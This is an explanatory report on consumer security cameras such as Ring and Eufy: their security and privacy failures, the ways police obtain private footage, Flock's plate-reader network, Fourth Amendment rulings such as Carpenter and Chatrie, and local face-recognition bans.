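The FTC counts at least 910 Ring accounts, with about 1,250 devices, in which an intruder opened a stored video, watched a live view or looked at the customer's profile. That is less than 2% of the accounts that were broken into. About 40% of the 1,250 devices were models that Ring markets for indoor use. Ring sold relatively few of those, so the intruders seem to have preferred them.

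Some intruders spoke to people through the cameras. One sexually propositioned and threatened an 87-year-old woman in an assisted living facility. Another taunted a child in her bedroom, and she became so afraid of the room that she needed therapy.

Between September 2017 and April 2019, security researchers warned Ring in four reports that its login pages were vulnerable to these attacks. One researcher guessed his own password after 1,000 tries without Ring noticing. The company accepted passwords as simple as "abcd1234". In a 2019 document, Ring employees wrote that it allowed thousands of login requests a second from a single internet address, when half a dozen a day would have been appropriate.

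In May 2019 Ring began offering two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. It left the feature off by default, and fewer than 2% of customers turned it on that year. These customers had bought a camera for security, so the low figure shows how much depends on the company's default settings.

Ring said it had fixed the problems on its own, years before the FTC began its inquiry. The complaint partly supports this, since the latest failing it lists ended in January 2020, more than three years before the FTC sued. But the complaint also shows that Ring acted late, after repeated warnings.

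Under the settlement, Ring paid $5.8 million. It also had to add privacy and security measures and delete the "data, models, and algorithms" it had derived from videos it reviewed unlawfully, according to EPIC's *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for "Egregious Violations of Users' Privacy"* (2023). The FTC (2024) later sent more than $5.6 million of the money to customers in 117,044 payments averaging about $48.

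The $5.8 million was trivial for Amazon. Ring could take in that much by selling about 58,000 of its $99.99 indoor cameras, and it had sold more than a million indoor cameras since 2016. The order to delete models was a more unusual penalty because it took away what Ring had gained from the footage. It may also have had little effect on Ring, which had probably replaced many of its 2017 models by then.

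### A camera sold as local

Eufy, a brand of the Chinese electronics company Anker, offered buyers a way to avoid these risks. It advertised cameras that stored footage in the home, with no cloud subscription and no company holding the videos.

In November 2022 the security researcher Paul Moore reported that his Eufy doorbell was sending pictures of visitors to a cloud server, although he hadn't turned on cloud storage. Others found that they could watch live video from Eufy cameras in an ordinary media player if they had the right web address. Eufy replied that it uploaded the pictures only to show them in phone notifications, and promised to explain this more clearly. Anker, Eufy's parent company, first denied that outsiders could watch the live video. In early 2023 it admitted that video viewed through its web portal had not been end-to-end encrypted.

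In January 2025, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reached a settlement with three companies that distribute eufy cameras. According to *Attorney General James Secures $450,000 from Companies Selling Home Security Cameras* (2025), her office found that the video streams were not always securely encrypted and that anyone with the link could open them without logging in. The distributors agreed to pay $450,000 and strengthen their protections. Hunton's *NY Attorney General Secures $450,000 Settlement Over eufy Home Security Camera* traces the investigation to the 2022 disclosure, more than two years before the settlement.

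Eufy's claim about storage was partly true, because the cameras did keep recordings at home. But many buyers would have understood it to mean that no pictures left the house.

An owner can't easily notice when a camera that stores video at home still uploads pictures or data about visitors. A camera that uploaded one 50-kilobyte picture for each of 200 events a day would send 10 megabytes, about one two-thousandth of a day's continuous video, which wouldn't stand out on a busy home network. If it uploaded a 3-kilobyte embedding for each event instead, the total would be 600 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph. An owner with some technical skill can see which servers a camera contacts, but not what it sends if the camera encrypts its traffic.

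Unplugging the router is a more useful test. If the camera can still describe a visitor without an internet connection, the model must be running in the home, but the camera could still upload the description once the connection is back. Most buyers therefore have to take the claim "processed on the device" on trust until a researcher like Moore examines the product.

A Google case shows that owners can also be wrong about what a company keeps. In February 2026, American investigators recovered footage from a Google Nest doorbell at the home of Nancy Guthrie, a missing woman in Arizona. Officials had said that the doorbell was disconnected and had no video storage subscription. According to CBS News' *Amazon ends Flock partnership after backlash over Super Bowl ad*, the footage came from "residual data". Many people would be glad that investigators could recover it, but an owner without a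 storage plan might reasonably have assumed that there was nothing to recover.

### The search for lost dogs

Ring launched Search Party in October 2025. A person who has lost a dog posts its picture in the Ring app, and a Ring user can then start a search. According to Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*, AI looks for the dog in recordings from other people's outdoor Ring cameras. The owner of a camera with a possible match gets an alert with the dog's picture and the footage, and can share the footage or ignore the request. The search ends after a few hours unless the person who posted the picture confirms that the dog is still missing. Search Party is free and available only in the United States. A related feature looks for smoke and flames during wildfires.

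Popular Science's *How the Ring Search Party feature works* explains that Search Party is on by default for all of Ring's outdoor cameras, so the software searches owners' footage unless they opt out. Ring tells customers that "nothing is shared automatically", which is true of the video, but owners are asked whether to share a clip only after the software has searched their footage. Consumer Reports also warns that owners might not realise some of Ring's sharing features are on by default.

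Ring had a practical reason for this default, since the search works only if many homes take part. In a letter to Ring, the Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi (2026) cites an estimate that 10 million Americans have its doorbells, which would be about one household in 13. If they all took part and their homes were randomly distributed, a dog that wandered past 40 homes would have a 96% chance of passing at least one participating doorbell. If only 2% of them opted in, the same share that had opted in to two-factor authentication in 2019, the chance would be about 6%. Far more people might opt in to help find a dog, but the network would still have far fewer cameras than it does under the default.

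Krishnamoorthi objected that turning the feature off took six steps in the app. He also called it a "24/7 surveillance network", which is an exaggeration if searches run only after somebody reports a missing dog. His point about consent is harder to answer, because the cameras also film people who never gave it. He asked Ring for its internal documents on using Search Party or similar features to identify individuals. As a member of the minority party in the House, he could not compel Ring to release them.

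Few people paid attention to Search Party until Ring advertised it during the Super Bowl in February 2026. The 30-second advertisement showed cameras across a neighbourhood finding a lost dog. Fortune's *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) reports that many viewers found the advertisement sinister and said they would turn the feature off. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that Ring could easily combine neighbourhood searches with Familiar Faces, its face recognition feature. Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, told CBS News that this was not surveillance and described the camera as "an intelligent assistant for you" that also helps its owner be a good neighbour.

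Later that month, 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand 'Search Party' Surveillance Beyond Dogs* quoted an email Siminoff had sent his staff soon after the launch. He wrote that Search Party was "first for finding dogs" and that he could now see a future in which Ring was able to "zero out crime in neighborhoods". Critics took the reference to crime to mean that Ring would eventually search for people.

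Ring disputed that reading. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'* said that Siminoff was speaking broadly about the long-term potential of several features that customers control. The spokesperson added that Search Party uses technology built specifically to detect dogs and "does not process human biometrics or track people".

That statement describes only what Search Party does now. Ring already sells the two abilities that a search for people would need, in Video Search and Familiar Faces. Each now works within one customer's account, whereas Search Party works across many. Ring could probably combine them through a software update, without new cameras. But the email doesn't prove that Ring plans to do so, and Ring's help page still lists only dogs and wildfires as things Search Party looks for.

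### The Flock deal that never started

In October 2025 Ring also announced a partnership with Flock Safety, the licence-plate camera company. The deal would have let police use Flock to ask Ring owners for footage through Ring's Community Requests tool, though owners could have refused.

Ring cancelled its deal with Flock days after advertising Search Party during the Super Bowl. Ring said that the work would take "significantly more time and resources than anticipated", and both companies called the decision mutual. Search Party had nothing to do with Flock, and Ring didn't mention the advertisement, but the timing suggests that the public reaction to it played a part. Both companies say that Flock never received any video from Ring customers.

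The deal could have weakened Ring's control over shared footage. Flock says that its customers own the data its cameras collect, and that it has "no ability to override" a police department that decides to work with a federal agency such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Local police might likewise have given such an agency footage that a Ring owner sent them through Flock, whatever Ring had promised the owner.

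### Who gets reported on Neighbors

Ring's Neighbors app, launched in 2018, lets people post clips and warnings for others nearby. Ring promoted it as the "new neighborhood watch". In *The Cop In Your Neighbor's Doorbell* (2022), Calacci, Shen and Pentland describe doorbell cameras as an opaque surveillance network that thousands of American law enforcement agencies use.

Ring's rules for the app forbid discrimination. Ring also encourages people to consider what made them suspicious of someone and whether the suspicion is reasonable. Users can flag posts that break the rules. These rules depend on the judgement of the person posting, who may be frightened or angry.

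The clips show how broadly people interpret "suspicious". Calacci and two colleagues later tested language models on 928 clips, and about three in five of the people in them were neither stealing nor trying to break in. Some of these people may have been doing something else wrong, but others had only come to a door, and their neighbours could now see them in an app about crime.

Research has linked the app's posts to racial bias, but the size of the effect is hard to measure. A count of the people in posts doesn't show who else walked past the same doors and wasn't posted, so it can't separate biased posting from differences in who was there. Researchers would need the footage that owners chose not to share.

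The Neighbors app also sent posts to police. The Markup's *Amazon's Neighborhood Watch Might Be Turning Police Officers into Reddit Moderators* (2023) describes a Los Angeles detective who received 63 emails from the app in one day. At two minutes each, the detective would have needed more than two hours to read them, much of it spent on disputes and suspicions that no officer would otherwise have heard about.

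Ring mentioned the role of the police in its early promotion of the app, yet none of the people interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Cameras, cops and paranoia* (2023) knew that police were receiving their posts. Most didn't mind and one was delighted, but one man said it was "not cool". The interviewees had all posted on the app, and the people in their videos might have answered differently.

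Ring continues to expand this kind of sharing. In September 2026 it launched a free feature for local alerts and safety updates that doesn't require a Ring device, according to *Ring launches new feature that helps neighbours share local alerts* (Wilmot, 2026).

### A camera that flies indoors

Ring's latest product, the Ring Drone Cam, is a camera that flies through the rooms of a home. Ring plans to start shipping it on 27 January 2027 for $249.99, if the Federal Communications Commission approves it. *Amazon's New Ring Security Cameras Can Fly Around Your House* (Gil, 2026) reports that the drone maps the home and flies for five to eight minutes at a time. The drone can follow a set route, go where the owner sends it, or take off when an alarm or another camera detects something.

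In *Amazon Ring's New Indoor Surveillance Drone Is Not Compatible with Privacy* (2026), Guariglia and Budington of EFF advise customers to think twice about buying the drone. In an interview summarised in TWiT.tv's *Is Amazon's Ring Drone Cam a Privacy Risk?* (2026), Guariglia said that Amazon has revealed little about how it stores, uses and deletes the drone's maps, and that guests and relatives may not have agreed to be filmed. He also warned that police requests to owners could extend to footage from inside the home, and that Ring can still access videos for up to 24 hours under its new encryption.

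Ring says that the camera stays off until a flight begins and that a light shows when it is recording. On Guariglia's last point, Ring says it can give police only "non-video information" about customers who use the new encryption or full end-to-end encryption. Guariglia objects that the company could still have access during the first day.

When Amazon announced the drone in 2020, it said that police could not request footage from Ring's indoor cameras, according to GPS Daily's *Wacky indoor Amazon drone takes on privacy skeptics*. During the six years it took to bring the drone to market, Ring agreed to limit how it shares videos with police and, according to EFF, began to undo those limits a year later. A buyer therefore has reason to check the current rules rather than rely on Amazon's 2020 statement.

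### What made companies change

The dates of the main changes give some idea of what prompted them.

| Change | Date | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Ring requires consent before service agents open videos | September 2017 | An employee reports a colleague |
| Ring limits engineers' access | February 2018 | Ring tries to attract a buyer |
| Ring offers two-factor authentication | May 2019 | Researchers' warnings and news of attacks on Google's Nest |
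| Ring improves its defences against password attacks | By January 2020 | News reports of hackers harassing families |
| Ring pays $5.8 million and deletes models | 2023 to 2024 | The FTC's case |
| Eufy's distributors agree to stronger protections | January 2025 | A researcher's disclosure and a state investigation |
| Ring cancels the Flock deal | February 2026 | Backlash against the Super Bowl advertisement |
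| Ring changes its encryption default | August 2026 | Months of criticism over privacy |

Most of Ring's own changes followed a complaint, bad publicity or a commercial need rather than a penalty. The FTC acted after Ring had fixed most of the problems described in the FTC's complaint. Timing can't prove what caused any of these changes, and companies rarely admit that they gave in to pressure. The prospect of a penalty may have encouraged some of the fixes.

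Publicity can change some of a company's practices quickly while leaving others in place. The Super Bowl advertisement probably helped to end the Flock deal within days, yet Search Party was still on by default when Krishnamoorthi wrote his letter more than two weeks later. Publicity also depends on the public being able to see the practice. Viewers could understand a neighbourhood of cameras searching for a dog, but Ring's staff had open access to bedroom videos for years before most customers heard about it. Companies can also reverse a voluntary change once public attention fades, as Ring did with its limits on sharing videos with police.

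Enforcement is slower than public outcry, but the FTC got refunds and the deletion of models, which no outcry had produced. It could also demand information that journalists usually have to get from leaks. The August 2026 encryption default is the most promising voluntary change because it restricts what Ring can do. But the data still goes to the cloud first, as Bonk (2026) notes in *Ring introduces better default encryption standards to address privacy concerns*.

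Law has had its clearest effect on where companies launch a product. Ring released Familiar Faces in most of the United States despite criticism from EFF and a senator, but not where local laws prevented it. People in those places didn't have to wait for a scandal or persuade Ring to change a default setting.

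## How do police get footage from private cameras?

American police can ask a camera's owner for footage, demand it with a legal order, or connect to a system the owner has already joined. These routes differ mainly in who has to agree, but none requires the consent of the person filmed.

| Route | What police do | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the owner | Knock on the door or post in an app | The owner |
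| Legal order | Serve a warrant or subpoena on the owner or the company | A judge, for a warrant; usually nobody, for a subpoena |
| Emergency disclosure | Tell the company that somebody is in imminent danger | The company |
| Camera registry | Look up who has a camera nearby, then ask for footage | The owner, once to join and again for each clip |
| Live feed | Open the camera on a police platform | The owner, when connecting the camera |
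| Shared network | Search records from many customers' cameras | The customers that share their records |

### Ring's request tools

Officers have long gone from door to door after a crime to ask for footage. Ring moved these requests into its app. At first it privately emailed camera owners on behalf of police, but in 2021 it switched to public posts on Neighbors, according to Consumer Reports' *Ring Ends Controversial 'Request for Assistance' Tool Used by the Police*. HotHardware's *Amazon's Ring Now Requires Police To Make Public Requests For Surveillance Video* reports that police could make two of these posts per incident, each covering at most half a square mile.

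Amazon (2022) defended the tool in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, citing an audit of Ring by New York University's Policing Project. The auditors found that the requests did not enable continuous, bulk surveillance and that most concerned relatively serious crimes, such as burglaries and shootings. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future told Consumer Reports that mass requests had always been dangerous and had made racial profiling worse. The findings Amazon quoted don't settle that dispute, because they cover what police asked for, not who appeared in the clips owners sent back.

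Ring dropped its Request for Assistance tool in January 2024. Kuhn (2024) announced the change in *Ring Announces New Neighbors App Features, Sunsets Request for Assistance Post*, alongside a feed of popular videos, but gave no specific reason for dropping the tool. Casuso (2024) reports in *Ring Discontinues App Police Use to Request Video Footage* that police in Santa Monica, California, expected some effect on their investigations. They could still ask residents for footage in person or get a warrant.

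Nineteen months later, Ring brought the idea back as Community Requests (Ring, 2025). It launched the service with Axon, the company behind the Taser and police body cameras (WBUR, *Ring says police partnerships help solve crimes*, 2025). A police agency states what it is investigating, the time and the area. Ring users in the area get a notification and an email, and any clips they choose to share go to Axon Evidence, a storage system for police.

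Owners no longer have to watch an hour of clips to respond to a police request. Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests* tells them to type what they are looking for, such as "blue sedan" or "person with a package". The owner's software therefore helps select the evidence, and its errors can affect which footage police receive.

Police can't see who ignored a request, which makes it easier to refuse in the app than when an officer asks in person. When owners share a clip, Ring automatically sends the investigator their home address and email address too. Owners have 60 days to respond and can't take a clip back after sharing it. Only local agencies can post requests, but once a clip is in Axon Evidence, the agency that requested it controls who sees it.

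Amazon told Senator Markey in 2022 that 2,161 law enforcement agencies were using Ring's public safety service, which lets them post on Neighbors. Markey's office (2022) said that was more than five times as many as in November 2019. In a second letter, Amazon (2025) reported 2,723 police departments in November 2025, an increase of 26%. Consumer Reports had already counted over 2,500 agencies in April 2023, so more than half of that increase came before Ring dropped its first request tool. About 15% of the roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States now use the service. Fewer may be able to request video, because that also requires an Axon account.

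Ring's cancelled deal with Flock would have given police a second way to send such requests.

### Legal orders and emergencies

Police who can't get footage from the owner can go to the camera company. Ring hands over video in response to a search warrant but not a subpoena. A judge must find probable cause to issue a warrant, but usually doesn't review the substance of a subpoena. Ring says it notifies the owner before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it or there are clear signs that someone used its products illegally. Ring can also preserve data for up to 180 days while police prepare their case.

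The number of search warrants Ring received rose quickly. Ring's *Law Enforcement Information Requests* counts 536 in 2019, and Ring provided at least some of the information in 79% of those cases. The figures in Ring's *Law Enforcement Information Requests in 2020* (2021) add up to 1,610 warrants, three times as many, with a response rate of 61%. Legal demands of all kinds rose 65% in 2021, according to IAPP's *Ring reports it provided record amount of doorbell footage to authorities*.

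Gizmodo's *Amazon's Ring app will no longer make it easy for cops* gives a later count of more than 2,000 government requests to Ring in the first half of 2023. Ring provided video in 40% of those cases, or at least 800 times. These figures don't show how many cameras or people the footage covered, because a single warrant can name several homes.

In an emergency, police can get footage without a warrant or the owner's consent. Federal law allows a company to disclose video if it believes in good faith that someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An officer fills in a request form, and Ring decides whether to hand over the video. Amazon's letter of 1 July 2022 reported 11 such disclosures so far that year.

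Eleven emergency disclosures is a small number next to the hundreds of warrants, and few people would want a company to wait for a judge during a kidnapping. But the company hears only the officer's account, and the owner usually learns of the disclosure afterwards. Amazon didn't say how many emergency requests it had refused, so the letter doesn't show how strictly Ring applies the emergency test.

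### Registries and live feeds

A camera registry is a list of owners who have told police that they have a camera. It normally includes addresses and contact details but no video, so it mainly saves officers from searching for cameras on foot. Officers can also use it to identify which homes to name in a warrant if an owner refuses to share footage.

Police get much more access through live platforms such as Axon's Fusus, which puts video from many public and private cameras on one map. Officers can open a connected camera without asking for each clip, and once the feeds are in one place, police can run a single model over all of them. Most of the private owners are businesses, and they can limit access, for example to emergencies. An owner agrees once, usually long before anyone knows what police will want to see, and customers and passers-by have no part in that decision.

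In 2022 Amazon said that Ring did not take part in police registries or in programmes that give police direct access to cameras. EFF's *Amazon Ring Cashes in on Techno-Authoritarianism and Mass Surveillance* warned in July 2025 that Ring planned to let police ask owners for live streams. In November 2025 Amazon told Markey that Ring had no mechanism for giving police live views. Both statements could be true, since Ring may not have carried out the plan by then.

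### Searching Flock's network

Flock's license plate readers record where and when a car passes, and the company says they make more than 20 billion scans a month. Customers can share their records, so an officer in one town can search records from cameras across the country. A homeowners' association that shares its records may not know who searches them or why.

In the best-known search, in 2025, the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, looked for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. Krishnamoorthi notes in his letter to Ring that the search covered 83,000 cameras, some of them in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff denied that the search was about an abortion, and Flock described it as a search for a missing person. But in a sworn statement, a detective described a "death investigation" into the fetus, and deputies had asked prosecutors about charging the woman. In August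 2026, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, was still calling 404 Media's report of the case "entirely false".

Some officers have used plate readers for private reasons. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, reviewed news reports published since 2024 and found 28 cases of officers using Flock or similar systems to stalk former partners. In Albany, New York, an investigator searched for her former girlfriend's plate almost 3,000 times. She was discovered through an outside tip rather than Flock's audit tool. News reports can't show how common this is, because they cover only the officers who got caught.

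Federal immigration agents gained access through local officers, who ran searches for them, and through a pilot programme that Flock itself ran in 2025 with two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security. Langley had falsely said that the company had no federal contracts. Flock stopped the pilot that August, citing "confusion and concerns". But in November 2026 its chief legal officer told West Virginia legislators that federal agencies were customers and could receive a city's data under a direct sharing agreement.

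Flock replies that its customers decide who gets their data. Langley has acknowledged that immigration agents can get it indirectly through local police, but said that Flock "can't make that our problem as a company". By the end of 2026, the company will require the use of its audit tool and a case number for every search. Only about a third of its police customers had used the tool before. Officers had entered gibberish and "LMAO" in the older field for a search's purpose, so a required field is a weak check unless a supervisor reads it. It is also hard to find out which agencies are searching. In Arizona, reporters found eight agencies that had no paid contract with Flock but had made more than 110,000 searches in four years.

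Police can now search for more than plates. Flock's FreeForm tool accepts descriptions in ordinary words, and police records show searches for people by race, clothing, tattoos and apparent political views. In August 2026 *Wired* described leaked instructions for OS Investigate, an agent Flock is testing with a small group of police. Many of the searches began with a place, a time or a pattern of behaviour, such as visiting three shops in three days. These are reverse searches, in which police start with a description and look for people who match it, with no suspect named beforehand.

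### Does private footage prevent or solve crime?

Ring built its early reputation on a trial in Los Angeles. In 2015 it put doorbells on about one home in ten in the Wilshire Park neighbourhood and reported that burglaries had fallen by 55%. *MIT Technology Review* examined the claim in 2018 and found the evidence flimsy.

Small numbers are one reason to doubt a reported fall in burglaries. Suppose a neighbourhood has 11 burglaries in one half-year and 5 in the next, a fall of 55%. If the risk had stayed the same and the 16 burglaries were spread at random across the year, a drop at least that large would still happen about one time in ten. A company that tries its product in several places can easily find one with an impressive result by chance.

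Flock's claims have similar problems. The company credited its cameras with an 80% fall in home burglaries in San Marino, California, in early 2021. Cyrus Farivar, writing for *Forbes* in 2024, found that burglaries there had risen slightly.

Research on cameras in general is more encouraging, but it mostly concerns closed-circuit television rather than doorbell cameras. In 2019, Piza, Welsh and colleagues reviewed 40 years of closed-circuit television studies and found that crime fell by about 13% on average compared with similar places without it. The effect was largest in car parks, and systems with staff watching the screens did better than those that only recorded. A doorbell camera that nobody watches is closer to a system that only records. A vision agent might make it more like a monitored system by raising an alert in time, but that is an untested guess.

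Footage probably does more to solve crimes than to prevent them. In 2017, Ashby studied about 250,000 crimes on British railways. Investigators had footage in 45% of cases and found it useful in 29%. For nearly every type of offence, crimes with useful footage were more likely to be solved. Railway stations have many cameras, good lighting and a single operator, so doorbell footage is probably less useful. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because officers look harder for footage when they think they can solve a case.

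Police accounts of Ring are mixed. NBC News asked 40 departments that had worked with the company about their results in 2020. Thirteen said the footage had led to no arrests, another 13 confirmed at least some, and most of the rest didn't know. In the search for Nancy Guthrie, doorbell footage gave investigators evidence they could hardly have got otherwise, but one success doesn't show how often cameras help or how many hours officers spend on useless clips.

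Automated alerts also have drawbacks. Police in Roseville, California, checked 1,427 Flock alerts from 2023 and 2024 about stolen cars and cars used in serious crimes, and found that 71% came from misread plates. Flock blamed older hardware and an unusual camera arrangement. Stolen cars are rare, so even a low error rate can produce mostly false alerts, as with burglars at a front door. A false plate alert, though, can lead armed officers to stop an innocent driver.

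Amazon's letters to Markey give the number of agencies and emergency disclosures. They omit how many Community Requests police have made, how many owners responded, how many arrests followed and how many uninvolved people appeared in the clips. Ring and Axon are well placed to collect the first two figures. Researchers could also use the period between January 2024 and September 2025, when Ring had no request tool, as a natural experiment. If the tool helped, police should have solved fewer parcel thefts during the gap than before or after it, and the difference should be larger in towns with many Ring cameras than in towns with few.

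### Warrants, consent and private searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and requires a warrant to rest on probable cause and specifically describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. The owner of the property doesn't have to be a suspect. The Supreme Court established this in 1978, in a case about a student newspaper that had photographs of a violent protest. An innocent owner of a doorbell camera therefore can't refuse a valid warrant for its recordings.

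Police don't need a warrant for footage if its owner consents. The people in the footage usually can't object, because courts let people challenge only searches that invade their own privacy, and the footage belongs to somebody else.

The Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to private people acting on their own initiative. If an owner asks a vision agent to find whoever took her parcel and then emails the clip to police, the government hasn't searched anything. Police may look at what she has already found, but they can't treat her email as permission to go through the rest of her account.

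The legal position changes when a private person acts for the state. To decide whether someone has done so, the Supreme Court looks at how much the government took part in or encouraged the search. Lower courts often ask whether police knew about the search and accepted it, and whether the private person meant to help them. An owner who searches her recordings for "blue sedan" in answer to a Community Request meets much of that test, but this seldom matters because she has agreed to the search.

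An officer who would need a warrant to film through a suspect's bedroom window can't avoid the Fourth Amendment by asking a neighbour to do it. Standing alerts are a harder case. Suppose police ask 40 owners to have their vision agents watch for one man and forward every match. Each owner consents and each camera films only the street, but together the cameras track the man's movements for the police.

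### From *Carpenter* to *Chatrie*

Under the third-party doctrine, American courts held for decades that people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as the numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to apply the doctrine to phone location records. Police had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court held that this was a search because the records revealed so much about his movements and because nobody can realistically live without a phone. It also wrote that its decision did not question the use of ordinary tools such as security cameras.

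*Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, concerned a search that began without a suspect. A robber had taken $195,000 from a Virginia credit union in May 2019. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* describes how it worked:

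1. Google provided location data, without names, for 19 devices that had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the half-hour before or after the robbery.
2. Police chose nine devices, and Google showed where they had been over a longer period, including outside the circle.
3. Police chose three of the nine, and Google provided the users' names and phone numbers. One user was Okello Chatrie.

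The Court held 6–3 that police had conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's data. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count and that Chatrie had chosen to share it with Google. Justice Elena Kagan rejected both arguments. She answered the first by writing, "Where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies." She answered the second by reasoning that people carry smartphones to use the apps on them, so they don't give up constitutional protection by accepting an app's terms.

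The Court didn't decide whether this warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that the second and third steps were unlawful because police and Google chose whom to investigate further without a judge. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that it is still unclear whether any geofence warrant can be valid. Chatrie will probably gain nothing from the ruling, because courts usually admit evidence that police collected in good faith under a warrant.

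Google ended mass geofence searches of its location data almost a year before the Court ruled on the practice. It did so by moving location histories from its servers to users' devices, and according to EFF, police have been unable to run these searches since July 2025.

### Would the ruling cover a search for a red jacket?

A search for everyone in a red jacket is structured like a geofence search. Police start with a place and a time but no suspect, and they examine many innocent people to find one suspect. After *Chatrie*, the government can't defend such a search just by pointing out that it covers only an hour.

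It is harder to say whose privacy the search invades. Kagan compared location history to emails and photographs that a user "reasonably views as his own", even when they are on a company's servers. That reasoning helps camera owners, because recordings in a cloud account are much like photographs in one. It does little for the man in the red jacket, who never had an account and doesn't own the video. He was also on a public street, in view of the kind of cameras that *Carpenter* did not restrict.

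His argument gets stronger as the search grows. Under *Carpenter*, people have a privacy interest in the record of their movements as a whole, and enough cameras can produce such a record. In June 2024, a trial judge in Norfolk, Virginia, used similar reasoning to hold that police needed a warrant to use location data from the city's 172 Flock cameras. Other judges have disagreed. *Are Flock cameras next?* (Trau, 2026) reports that *Chatrie* has revived the question. *Require Police to Get a Warrant to Search ALPR Data* (Schwartz and Cao, 2026) argues that police should need a warrant for every search of plate-reader records.

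For now, the law probably requires police to get a warrant to make a company hand over an owner's video, but not when owners volunteer clips. It is still unsettled whether someone who was filmed can object when police combine weeks of footage from many cameras.

Companies can also contest broad searches before a judge rules on the evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) describes a 2023 warrant for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the two main parties' headquarters before somebody planted pipe bombs there. Google called the demand "grossly overbroad" and fought it in court. Homeowners who receive a warrant for a doorbell recording rarely have lawyers available to do the same.

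### A man in a red jacket and 40 homes

Suppose somebody broke into a car, and a witness saw a man in a red jacket nearby between 9 and 10 p.m. Police want footage from the 40 homes with cameras on the surrounding streets. If each home's camera recorded five 30-second clips in that hour, there are 200 clips, or 100 minutes of video.

Suppose the man appears in eight of the clips. If a natural-language search finds 70% of the right clips and wrongly includes 5% of the others, it will return about six clips of him and ten of other people. The results could be worse in practice, because software can't tell a red jacket from a green one in grey infrared footage.

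Police could start with a Community Request, but their description, "a man in a red jacket", breaks Ring's rules. Ring's *Community Request* says that race, height, age and sex are too general and that police must add two distinctive features. The jacket is one, so police would need another, such as a bicycle. The rule prevents the vaguest requests, but it applies only to the post, so an owner can still search for "man" and send whatever comes up.

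If the owners use a cloud service and don't respond, police can ask a judge for a warrant directed at the company. Police would have to explain why each of the 40 accounts is likely to contain evidence. The simplest warrant orders the company to hand over every clip from that hour, which gives police 192 clips that don't show the man. A narrower warrant has the company run the search and hand over only the 16 results. That exposes fewer people, but a model's results determine who comes under suspicion. Under Jackson's reasoning, a judge should approve each further step, such as identifying the people in the clips.

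Under Ring's new default, the company loses access to a video after a day. TechSpot's *Ring rolls out new privacy-focused encryption* (2026) notes that this could limit what Ring can give police. A warrant that reaches Ring a week after the break-in may produce no video, in which case police would have to go back to the owners.

If the footage is stored only in the homes, police have to approach the owners from the start.

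| Question | Footage on a company's servers | Footage stored in 40 homes |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do police approach? | One company | Up to 40 owners |
| Who can resist? | The company, and perhaps owners who get notice | Each owner, until police bring a valid order |
| Who runs the search? | The company, police or a willing owner | A willing owner, or police with a seized or copied recorder |
| What else might police see? | Other clips from that hour | Anything on the recorder that the warrant allows them to examine |

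Forty visits take time, which discourages police from asking for footage over trivial offences. But a recorder may also overwrite the one useful clip before they reach it. If an owner refuses, a search can be more intrusive when footage is stored locally than when it is in the cloud. Officers with a warrant may take the recorder or copy its disk, which could hold indoor video and years of captions, whereas a cloud company can send them a single hour of video.

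Whether an owner has to search the footage for police depends on the type of order. A search warrant authorises officers to search and doesn't normally require the owner to do it for them. A subpoena can require the owner to look for existing records and hand them over, but it generally can't require anyone to create new ones. If the recorder has already saved the caption "man in red jacket, 21:14", police can demand it like any other document. Asking the owner to have a model write new descriptions of old video looks more like creating a record. Using the search box to find existing clips falls between the two, and courts haven't settled how the old rules apply to it.

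If the video is gone and only the model's caption survives, police have no way to check details such as the colour of a jacket or whether the wearer was a man. An owner who routinely deletes captions along with the video would have nothing to hand over. But the owner has to set that schedule in advance, because deleting the captions after police demand them can be a crime.

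## What have local bans and ordinances achieved?

A city can decide what its own police buy and use, though it can't change the Fourth Amendment. Some American cities ban their agencies from using face recognition. Others require public approval before police use any surveillance technology, and regular reports afterwards. At least two have also restricted how private businesses and individuals use face recognition.

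| Kind of law | Whom it binds | Examples | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on government face recognition | Police and other city agencies | San Francisco (2019), Portland, Oregon (2020), New Orleans (2020) | New Orleans lifted much of its ban in 2022 |
| Approval and reporting rules | Police and other city agencies | San Francisco, Berkeley | San Francisco voters loosened the rules for police in 2024 |
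| Ban on private face recognition | Businesses and individuals | Portland (2021), Baltimore (2021) | Baltimore's ban expired at the end of 2022 |

Local bans and ordinances have had the most effect on equipment that a city buys and runs itself, and much less where private owners run the cameras and pass the results to police, as someone with a vision agent could.

### San Francisco

In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban face recognition by its own agencies. The same law, now Chapter 19B of the San Francisco Administrative Code, requires departments to write a policy for each of their other surveillance tools, get the Board of Supervisors (the city's legislature) to approve it, and report on the tool every year. The board amended the ban within months, partly because it had outlawed city-issued iPhones that unlock with the user's face.

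The law's first big test involved private cameras. During the protests over George Floyd's murder in 2020, police watched live video for about a week from a business district's network of more than 300 cameras. Protesters sued, with help from EFF and the ACLU. A trial judge ruled for the city in 2022 because police had already used the network before the law took effect.

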